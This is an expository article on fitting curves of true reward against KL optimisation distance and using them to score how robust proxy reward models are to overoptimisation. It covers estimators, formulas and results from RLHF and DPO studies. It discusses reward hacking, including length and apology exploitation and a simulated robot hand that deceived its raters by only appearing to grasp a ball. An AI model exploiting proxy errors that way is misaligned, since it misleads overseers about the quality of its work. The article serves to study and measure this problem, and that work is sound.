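# Fitted curves of true reward against optimisation distance, and their use as robustness scores for proxy rewards

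## What the curve shows and why it might measure robustness

A gold curve plots how well an AI system meets its true objective as its developers optimise it further for an imperfect substitute. Researchers draw these curves mostly for language models. Nobody can define "a helpful answer" in a form that a computer can maximise, and having people check every answer is slow and expensive. Developers therefore train a second model to predict people's judgements, and optimise the language model for the second model's scores. This usually improves the answers at first, but further optimisation stops helping and then makes them worse, so the curve rises, peaks and falls.

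Since 2022 researchers have summarised these graphs with short formulas that have two adjustable coefficients. The coefficients determine where the curve peaks, how high the peak is and how fast the curve then declines, so they might serve as a robustness score for the proxy reward. It is less clear whether they are reliable enough to choose between two proxies.

### Policies, reward models and two kinds of reward

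A policy is the model that produces the responses. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The reference policy is the policy before optimisation, usually a language model already trained to imitate human demonstrations.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had labellers pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, then trained the reward model to score the preferred summary higher. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write the predicted probability that response A beats response B as 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)). Equal scores therefore mean a 50% chance that A wins, a lead of 1 for A means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding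 the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so only differences between scores have meaning, and the zero point has to be chosen. For a gold curve, zero is the average score of the reference policy.

The proxy reward is the score that developers optimise, normally the output of a reward model. The gold reward is the score that an experimenter treats as the true objective. Human judgement would be the natural choice for the gold reward, but plotting a whole curve takes many labels at many points, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*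 (2023) explains that the proxies are smaller than the gold model to imitate real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture. The setup leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

### Optimising a policy, and how far it moves

The simplest way to optimise for a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It doesn't change the model's weights.

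Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model's weights. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Most developers also subtract a penalty, scaled by a number called lambda, for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is also the standard measure of how much optimisation has taken place.

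KL divergence compares two probability distributions. For each response one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the optimised policy and its probability under the reference policy, and then averages these logarithms over the responses of the optimised policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In a made-up example, a prompt has only two possible responses, a direct answer and an apology. The reference policy gives the answer 90% of the time and apologises 10% of the time, while the optimised policy does each half the time. The KL divergence is

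0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

If the optimised policy apologises 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 1.76 nats, and if it always apologises, 2.30. Turning a rare response into a common one requires a large KL divergence. In the first case, swapping the roles of the two policies gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that practitioners call it one. The horizontal axis of a gold curve is the square root of the KL divergence, called the optimisation distance, which is about 0.71 in the first case.

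OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post of April 2022, reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

### Goodhart's law and the shape of the curve

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975, arguing that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The same problem in machine learning is called overoptimisation, which means continuing to optimise the proxy after this has begun to lower the gold reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same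 task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but the problem lies in what the reward model rewards.

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a typical gold curve starts at distance zero, where the policy is still the reference policy and the gain is zero by definition. The proxy and gold rewards rise together at first, because the responses still resemble those the proxy was trained on, and among these a higher score tends to mean a better response. The gold reward then climbs more slowly than the proxy reward, as more of the favoured responses owe their scores to the proxy's mistakes. It peaks at the distance where the harm from these responses cancels the remaining improvement. Past the peak, the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, so the peak can't be located from the proxy reward alone.

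The mistakes can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned in training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

A curve this smooth appears only when scores are averaged over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues list the responses that best-of-n selects as n grows. With 10 samples it selects "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 it selects a sentence about a tornado, which scores 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000 it selects a pothole, and the gold score rises back to 0.55, so a single riddle isn't enough to locate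 the curve's peak.

Not every experiment shows the initial rise in true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies a legal reasoning model, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 0.50 to 0.33. If accuracy peaked, it did so before the first checkpoint. Each accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points (calculated from the sample size), so the exact slope is unreliable. The decline itself is clear, because accuracy on a larger set of 320 cases had fallen by 0.43 by the end of training.

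### From a straight line to a fitted curve

Researchers had observed the fall in true reward before anyone fitted a formula to it. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising policies under a range of penalty strengths and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. They also used best-of-n to optimise against several reward models and against ROUGE, an automatic metric that scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. The difference was large enough to see on a plot without fitting a curve.

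The square-root axis goes back to Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence and found a roughly straight line for much of training. When they used the same reward models for training and scoring, policies of different sizes gave roughly parallel lines. They suggested that most of RLHF makes only small changes to the policy, and that a roughly linear relation is expected for such changes. However, the reward they plotted was a model's score that no human had confirmed.

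Bai and colleagues also looked for exploitation in another way. They split their comparison data into halves, trained one reward model on each half, optimised policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two sets of scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower than the first's. In one prominent run, this gap appeared from about 150,000 training samples onwards. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues called these experiments inconclusive because both models might make the same mistakes. That caution looks right, since crowdworkers' ratings of snapshots from a later series of policies showed improvement but did not match what the reward models predicted.

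Gao and colleagues kept the square-root axis and fitted the bend and fall of the gold reward, which a straight line cannot describe. They used one two-coefficient formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning. The coefficient that governs the decline shrank smoothly as the proxy model grew, and they took this to reflect "smooth improvements in model robustness". The idea of using the fitted curve to score robustness seems to start with that remark.

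### Choosing between two reward models

Suppose a developer has two reward models, one that picks the labellers' choice in 72% of held-out comparisons and one that does so in 73%, and has to decide which will withstand more optimisation. These figures are invented, but quite different reward models can easily end up a point or two apart. When Stiennon and colleagues' labellers compared news summaries, they agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, and the larger reward model agreed with them 66.5% of the time. On the Reddit data, doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1% to accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8%.

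Accuracy is a poor guide to the choice even when the gap is wider. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy optimised for it, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different results. The prompts used to measure accuracy also matter. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the public test set RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the language model, and accuracy on prompts from the training set was a substantially better predictor.

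This is partly because held-out comparisons mostly contain responses from policies that have had little optimisation. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from policies trained with human feedback. Averages can also hide poor performance on the cases that optimisation amplifies, as *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies, reports for a visual reward model.

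A gold curve tests the proxy on the responses that optimisation actually turns up, which is its appeal. A high peak means that there is a lot to gain from the proxy. A late peak means that the developer can optimise for longer before the mistakes take over. A slow decline makes it cheap to overshoot, and overshooting is likely, since outside an experiment there is no gold reward to signal when to stop. The three do not have to go together, as a made-up pair of proxies shows:

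| Optimisation distance | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, proxy A | Gold reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.00 | 0.72 |

Proxy A has the higher peak, but by a distance of 6 the true reward under A has fallen back to its starting value, while under proxy B it has barely declined. B is therefore more robust, but A is still the better choice for a developer who stops at a distance of 3 or 4.

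Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with equal validation loss (the average penalty for poor predictions on held-out comparisons) would be equally robust, whatever their sizes and amounts of training data. If so, measuring a gold curve would take extra work without adding any information about robustness beyond the validation loss. They found "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis, so the curve might still add something, but this has not been established.

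A score from the curve would have to be repeatable to help the developer choose between proxies. Retraining the same proxy from a different random seed, or drawing a new set of prompts, should give nearly the same score, and the spread between repeats has to be smaller than the gap between the proxies' scores.

A robustness score would also have to be comparable between proxies. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so peaks at 10 nats under the two methods are not comparable. The differences across tasks are even larger. The legal model's accuracy was already falling at a logged KL of less than 0.01 nats, about a thousandth of OpenAI's typical figure. It is hard to say how much of that gap is due to the proxy rather than the task, the training method or the way KL was estimated.

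Most importantly, a developer would have to be able to use the score to predict from a modest amount of optimisation what a larger amount will do, preferably to human judgements as well as to a gold model's scores. The score would also have to predict this better than accuracy or validation loss does. A score that requires measuring the whole curve comes too late to help, because by then the developer can see from the curve where to stop.

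## Measuring the two axes: true reward and optimisation distance

Errors in measuring either axis of a gold curve affect the fitted coefficients, so two proxies can get different scores merely because they were measured differently. The standard procedure comes from Gao and colleagues, and several of its steps require choices that shift or stretch the curve.

### Setting up the experiment

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a reference policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote two responses to each prompt, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model scored both. The response with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred, however small the difference. They held back 10% of the 100,000 labelled pairs to compute validation loss. To compare proxies of different sizes, they trained each one on the other 90,000 pairs. They discarded two proxies smaller than 3 million parameters because their accuracy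 was close to chance. They then optimised responses against each remaining proxy separately, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with lambda set to zero. The gold model scored the resulting responses but was not used in the optimisation.

The proxy's task is easier than real preference learning when the response with the higher gold score is always labelled as preferred, because human labellers often disagree about responses of similar quality. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, and the results were noisier. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested both kinds of label in a larger experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. When they drew each label with the probability implied by the gold scores, 33.6% of their 300,000 labels were reversed. A curve based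 on noise-free labels therefore describes a proxy with cleaner training data than most developers have.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Gao and colleagues shift the gold scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and divide them by their standard deviation, so a gain of 0.5 means half a standard deviation. Changing the unit multiplies alpha, beta and the peak height by the same factor but doesn't change the peak's location.

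Peak heights from different experiments are comparable only if the standard deviations used to scale them are too. Suppose gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and average scores for different prompts also have a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is then 1.41. Dividing by 1.41 instead of 1 shrinks every gain by 29%, although the proxy is no worse. Aouad and colleagues use one fixed standard deviation, which keeps the curves within their study comparable.

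The proxy scores need a different correction. If one response's gold score is 0.2 higher than another's, it has a 55% chance of being preferred, but the training label records only which response scored higher, so the proxy becomes overconfident. Gao and colleagues therefore multiply each proxy's scores by a constant that brings its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's. This doesn't change the ranking of responses, so best-of-n selects the same ones. Gao and colleagues think it probably makes no difference to reinforcement learning either, because their training algorithm adjusts for the scale of the scores. The correction matters mainly for graphs that show the proxy score.

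### Distance under best-of-n

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence from a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For any response, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that have a lower proxy reward. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so it has density 1. The best of n draws has u below t only if all n draws do, which happens with probability t^n, so u then has density n × u^(n − 1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n × u^(n − 1)) over these best draws, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times their average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

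| Samples per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Optimisation distance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.83 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Distance becomes expensive quickly. Going from 2.43 to 3.16 takes 60 times as many samples.

The formula does not include the proxy. At n = 1,000, every proxy gets a distance of 2.43, even one that assigns scores at random and improves nothing. Best-of-n curves are therefore easy to compare, because they share a horizontal axis with no sampling noise.

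Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper bound on the true KL. The derivation treats u as continuous, which fails when single responses have a substantial probability. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the reward favours one of them. The true KL can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing as n increases.

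For long responses the error is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, a δ of one in 100 million keeps the error below 0.02 nats. A response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a typical probability of 0.8 per token has a probability of about two in 10 billion. For prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already noticeably too high at around n = 20.

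The overshoot can also differ between proxies. In the invented prompt from earlier, the reference policy gives a direct answer 90% of the time and an apology 10% of the time. At n = 10, the formula gives 1.40 nats. A proxy that prefers apologies selects an apology in 65% of cases, for a true KL of 0.89 nats. A proxy that prefers the answer selects it almost every time, for a true KL of 0.11 nats. Plotting both at 1.40 makes two different changes look the same size. Beirami and colleagues' estimator, which uses the reference policy's probability of the selected response, followed the exact KL closely in their numerical examples. It is a sensible replacement for the formula when many prompts have short answers.

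### One pool of responses for every n

The vertical axis is the average gold reward of the winning response at each n. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw n responses, record the winner's gold score and repeat. At n = 1,000, this method uses 1,000 responses for each gold score and does not reuse them for any other n.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a study of a model that answers questions by browsing the web, introduced a method that takes less computation. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both adopted it. The method draws one pool of N responses per prompt and averages the winner's gold score over every possible subset of n responses. This doesn't require listing the subsets. When the pool is sorted by proxy reward, the response in place i from the bottom wins exactly those subsets whose other n − 1 members rank below it, so its weight in the average is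 C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

In a made-up pool of four, ordered from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, the gold scores are 0.0, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.2:

| n | Weights of the four responses | Average gold reward | Change from n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
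| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Four responses are enough to show a full rise and fall. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many such pools it gives the right average for every n up to N. But the top-ranked response has a weight of n/N, so at n = N each prompt contributes a single gold score. This makes the estimate least precise at the right-hand end of the curve, where any decline is most visible. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts, over a million in all, but their last point averages only 128 gold scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.09. Neighbouring points also share most of their responses, so their errors are correlated and the curve can look smooth even where it is inaccurate.

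### Distance for a trained policy

The KL of a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no simple formula, and calculating it exactly would require a sum over every possible response. Researchers instead estimate it by averaging the log-probability ratios over a sample of the optimised policy's responses.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but often very noisy. It can even be negative, although a true KL divergence never is. Suppose the optimised policy answers the invented prompt half the time and apologises the other half. Each answer then contributes −0.59 and each apology +1.61, for a true average of 0.51. With four samples, the estimate is negative whenever at most one is an apology, which happens 31% of the time. A negative estimate has no real square root, so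 the point cannot be plotted.

Many software libraries for RLHF include a variant that John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds to each term the ratio of the reference probability to the optimised probability, minus one. In the example, the contributions become 0.21 and 0.81, which still average 0.51 and are never negative. But Amini and colleagues show that the variance of this version can be unbounded, which is likely to be a problem under heavy optimisation. Suppose the policy now apologises 99.9% of the time, for a true KL of 2.29 nats. A set of 1,000 samples contains no direct answer 37% of the time, and in those cases Schulman's version gives 1.40, while the plain average gives 2.30.

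Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, which computes the exact KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response and adds up the values. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain average. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model they had trained to write positive film reviews, it gave the most stable estimates of the methods they compared. It needs no extra computation, so there is little reason to use another estimator when measuring a gold curve.

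Because of the square root, an error of a given size changes the distance most near the origin. At 25 nats, an error of 0.5 nats changes the distance by about 0.05. At 1 nat, the same error turns a distance of 1 into 0.71 or 1.22. Errors at the start of the curve therefore make alpha, which sets the early gain, unreliable.

Smoothing a noisy training log with a moving average also makes the logged values lag behind the current policy. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At step 100, an average over the last 20 steps would therefore give about 81% of the current KL, or about 90% of the distance, which is the square root of KL. Drawing new samples from each saved version of the policy avoids this lag.

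The measured distance also depends on whether a log gives KL per response or per token. A 200-token response at 0.05 nats per token has a KL of 10 nats, so the distance is 3.16 using KL per response and 0.22 using KL per token. The two conventions differ only by a constant factor if response length stays fixed, but proxies often reward length. If responses grow to 400 tokens while their KL doubles to 20 nats, the per-token figure stays at 0.05 and the policy appears not to have moved any further. A gold curve needs KL per response, and a logged KL as low as the legal model's 0.01 nats is hard to interpret without knowing which convention applies.

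Aouad and colleagues avoid most of these problems by simulating a trained policy. They weight each of the 8,192 responses in a pool in proportion to e^(proxy score / lambda), which approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally reach. They can then compute the KL and the average gold reward on the pool exactly. The KL cannot exceed ln 8,192, about 9 nats, and the method does not capture how a real training run differs from the ideal.

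### Other horizontal axes

The number of training steps is the simplest alternative to distance. If KL grows with the square of the steps, distance grows roughly in proportion to them, so within a single run the two axes give curves of similar shape. Across runs, the same number of steps can correspond to different distances. A higher learning rate moves the policy further per step, and with a strong KL penalty, KL levels off while training continues. Gao and colleagues also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps.

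The proxy score has a stronger case as the distance axis, because it is the quantity being optimised. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that KL can be misleading, because a change unrelated to the reward increases it without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than they did against KL. However, this makes proxies harder to compare, because each is plotted on its own scale. A proxy that gives inflated scores to bad responses stretches its own axis, so the decline in true reward looks gentler. Gao and colleagues also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score as a function of KL, which makes it hard to convert one axis into the other.

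Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, dispensed with the reference policy. RePO trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. They measured optimisation distance by the reward margin, which is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They put this margin, without taking its square root, into the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. Across six settings of the method's one adjustable parameter, performance rose and then fell, and they report that the formula fitted this relationship accurately.

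That is a useful way to monitor training, but the coefficients do not mean the same thing as Gao and colleagues' alpha and beta. Their curve starts at the reference policy, but a margin of zero does not correspond to that policy. An untrained model may already give the preferred responses a higher or lower probability than the rejected ones, and the formula cannot take a negative margin. The win rates do not start at zero either. Before this training, the Llama and Gemma models had length-controlled win rates of 24% and 49% on AlpacaEval 2, one of the two benchmarks in the study. A two-coefficient formula can fit a simple hump-shaped curve on many axes, so a good fit does not show that the margin measures distance.

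### Choosing the gold standard

The gold standard has to be practical to run on thousands of responses and accurate on the unusual ones that optimisation produces. A large reward model easily meets the first requirement, but the second is hard to check because the model's accuracy is usually known only for ordinary responses. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) warn in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that their gold model's 79% agreement with Reddit votes on human-written stories does not show that it is reliable on stories from an optimised policy.

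A language model acting as judge gives a win rate instead of a score, and win rates have a ceiling. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats the reference policy in at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons, which is 91% at n = 10 and 99.9% at n = 1,000, even when the reward model that selected the responses is also the judge. A curve drawn in win rates therefore flattens even if the proxy makes no mistakes, and the fitted value of beta can partly reflect this ceiling instead of errors in the proxy. Judges may also favour long answers. Wu and colleagues suspect this happened on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with no penalty for length, where a rival method sometimes scored higher than theirs with responses about 50% longer. If the proxy also overvalues length, the judge may rate overly long responses as improvements.

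Measuring true reward with human ratings is expensive. Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons, or 50,000 for a curve of 20 points. Nakano and colleagues instead used human ratings to check a second reward model, trained on separate data. They found that its scores predicted human preferences between best-of-n answers well up to n = 64. They expected the scores to be too high beyond some larger n, because optimisation would eventually exploit the second model's mistakes as well. In the table above, n = 64 corresponds to a distance of 1.78, while Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves extend to 3.16. Even if the result carries over to Gao and colleagues' task, it covers little more than the first half of the axis.

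Some tasks have outcomes that can be checked directly, such as the answer to a sum or the verdict in a decided legal case. Scoring these responses doesn't require a learned model, so the gold standard can't share the proxy's errors. The scores are noisy, though, because each response is marked only right or wrong. With 1,000 prompts and half the answers correct, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The scores also measure only the outcome, so a correct verdict that rests on bad reasoning still counts as correct.

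### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

If a gold model's score equals what people want plus some error, a policy that exploits the error earns a higher gold reward, and the curve shows an improvement.

Part of the error can come from the labels. Gao and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people judging it believed it was and approved. A gold model trained on their judgements would probably also give the behaviour a high score, so a curve based on its scores would not show the failure.

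The proxy can also share the gold model's errors, because it learns from the gold model's labels. Responses that exploit a shared error raise both scores, so the peak appears later and the decline slower than they really are. Gao and colleagues, whose models all use the GPT-3 architecture, warn that substantial correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings. Aouad and colleagues use a Llama-based gold model with Qwen-based proxies, which probably reduces the correlation, though models from different companies still learn from similar text.

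A proxy from the gold model's own family may share more of the gold model's errors than a proxy from another family, and so look more robust even if the two are equally good. If every proxy shared those errors to the same degree, their ranking might still be right. Scoring the existing responses with a second gold model from a different family is a partial check that needs no new optimisation. If the two proxies swap ranks, the original ranking depended on the choice of gold model.

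## Choosing a formula and testing it on unseen data

Gao and colleagues fitted these two formulas to their measured points:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(alpha − beta d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(alpha − beta log d)

Here d is the optimisation distance, R(d) is the average gold reward at that distance minus the reference policy's average, and log is the natural logarithm. The best-of-n formula expands to the quadratic alpha d − beta d², or alpha √KL − beta KL in terms of KL.

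In both formulas, the term in brackets is the average gain per unit of distance. In the quadratic formula, that average starts at alpha and falls by beta with each unit. In the logarithmic formula, it falls by 0.69 beta each time the distance doubles, so the decline past the peak is gentler. Alpha is the initial slope in the quadratic formula, but in the logarithmic formula it is the gold reward at a distance of 1, where log d is zero.

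These made-up coefficients give both curves a peak of 1.00 at a distance of 3:

| Distance (d) | Quadratic (alpha 0.667, beta 0.111) | Logarithmic (alpha 0.700, beta 0.333) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 6.0 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

The curves are similar around the peak but very different at twice the peak distance. Beta is three times as large in the logarithmic formula even though the peaks coincide, so betas from different formulas can't be compared.

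### The start of the curve and the rejected formulas

Gao and colleagues define R(0) = 0. The quadratic formula already gives zero there. The logarithm of zero is undefined, but d log d approaches zero as d does, so the logarithmic curve also starts from zero.

However, the formula starts too steeply. With the coefficients in the table, its slope is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 1.13 at 0.1 and 1.90 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. This would mean that the first tiny change to a policy brings an unlimited gain per unit of distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails near the origin.

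Two alternative formulas start with a finite slope of alpha. One replaces log d with log(1 + d), but it extrapolated substantially worse to larger distances. Fitting a number in place of the 1 would add a third coefficient. The other is a power law, R(d) = d(alpha − beta d^gamma), in which the exponent gamma is a third coefficient. Its best fits had small values of gamma, which make the curve almost the same as the logarithmic formula's.

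Since d^gamma equals e^(gamma log d), it is close to 1 + gamma log d when gamma is small, so (d^gamma − 1)/gamma is close to log d. At d = 5, where log d is 1.61, (d^gamma − 1)/gamma is 4.00 for gamma = 1, 1.75 for gamma = 0.1 and 1.62 for gamma = 0.01. For small gamma, the bracket of the power law is therefore roughly (alpha − beta) − beta gamma log d, which has the same form as the bracket of the logarithmic formula, with different names for the coefficients.

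The finite slope is also less of an advantage than it seems, because it can still be very steep. A power law with gamma = 0.05 needs an alpha of about 7.4 to imitate the logarithmic curve in the table, which makes its slope at the origin more than ten times its average gain over the first unit of distance.

With gamma = 1, the power law is exactly the quadratic formula. The two published formulas therefore correspond to different values of gamma, so estimating gamma with an error bar is a direct way to test which one a set of measurements supports.

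Gao and colleagues had less success fitting the proxy's own scores. For best-of-n, the scores looked linear but curved slightly, so a straight line fitted poorly. The formulas for the gold reward could be reused with a much smaller beta, but they systematically underestimated proxy scores at large distances under both optimisation methods. They are therefore unreliable for forecasting the gap between proxy and gold reward.

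### A prediction made in advance

A formula chosen to fit a set of points will usually fit them well, so a better test uses points that played no part in the choice. Gao and colleagues chose the quadratic formula when they had best-of-n data only up to n = 1,000, then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000. They report that the formula's prediction was accurate, but they show this in a graph and give no numerical error.

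The new experiment extended the distance by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, but that is enough to distinguish formulas that fit the earlier points about equally well. Suppose the true curve is quadratic, with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.2, and someone fits the logarithmic formula to evenly spaced points up to 2.43. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.03, which noise could easily hide. At 3.16, the fitted curve gives 1.49 and the true value is 1.16, so the error is about ten times as large. The fitted curve is also still rising there, although the true curve has passed its peak.

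The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the lower-distance part of each curve and compared the extended curve with the rest. But they had chosen the logarithmic formula after experimenting with the full curves, and had rejected log(1 + d) partly because it extrapolated poorly, so the held-out points had probably already influenced the choice of formula. The test still checks whether coefficients estimated early in a run describe the later part, but not whether someone who had seen only the early part would have chosen this formula. Gao and colleagues describe only the best-of-n result as a true advance prediction.

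Both tests used one family of models and one set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results on the WebGPT question-answering task but do not report fitted coefficients for it.

### A test on methods without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the main test of the logarithmic formula in a different setting. The test covered three methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, the best known being direct preference optimisation (DPO).

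For each pair, DPO measures how much the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy. It subtracts the same quantity for the rejected response and multiplies the difference by lambda. The result is a margin, and the three methods differ in how they penalise it:

- DPO's penalty shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so there is always some pressure to widen the margin.
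- Identity preference optimisation (IPO) penalises the squared difference between the margin and 1.
- Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) penalises only margins below 1.

With a smaller lambda, the policy has to change its probabilities more to achieve the same margin, so it can move further from the reference policy.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 63 combinations of three methods, seven values of lambda and three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. The sizes were 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each run made one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs of Reddit summaries, and they also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints from each run. The gold reward was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts to the summaries in the dataset.

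Win rates rose and then fell with KL under all three methods. When lambda was small, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse as KL kept growing. An experiment on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model showed similar trends on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers.

At the same values of lambda, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger models, performed worse and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation, and under IPO it showed little or none. In these methods one network is both the policy and an implicit reward model, so changing its size changes both, and the results can't cleanly separate the effect of proxy size from that of policy size. Gao and colleagues varied the two separately.

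Length alone did not explain the decline, since training the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction changed the curve but did not remove the decline. The implicit reward model's accuracy on preference pairs was also a poor predictor of the win rate. The two had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and they had a weak positive correlation for IPO only because larger models did better on both.

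Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the cause may differ from the one in ordinary RLHF. The preference pairs cover very few of the possible responses, so they leave the probabilities of the others almost unconstrained. In their simplest example, the data contain two responses, each preferred once to the other. DPO's loss is equally low whether the policy splits its probability between these two or puts all of it on an unrated third response.

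They then fitted the logarithmic formula to the win rates. It described them accurately, with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL. This supports the square-root axis more than the logarithm, because a quadratic in KL contains d² and d⁴ but no term in d. Without a constant, such a curve starts flat when plotted against distance and can't reproduce a steep early rise. A quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, had about the same error as the logarithmic formula.

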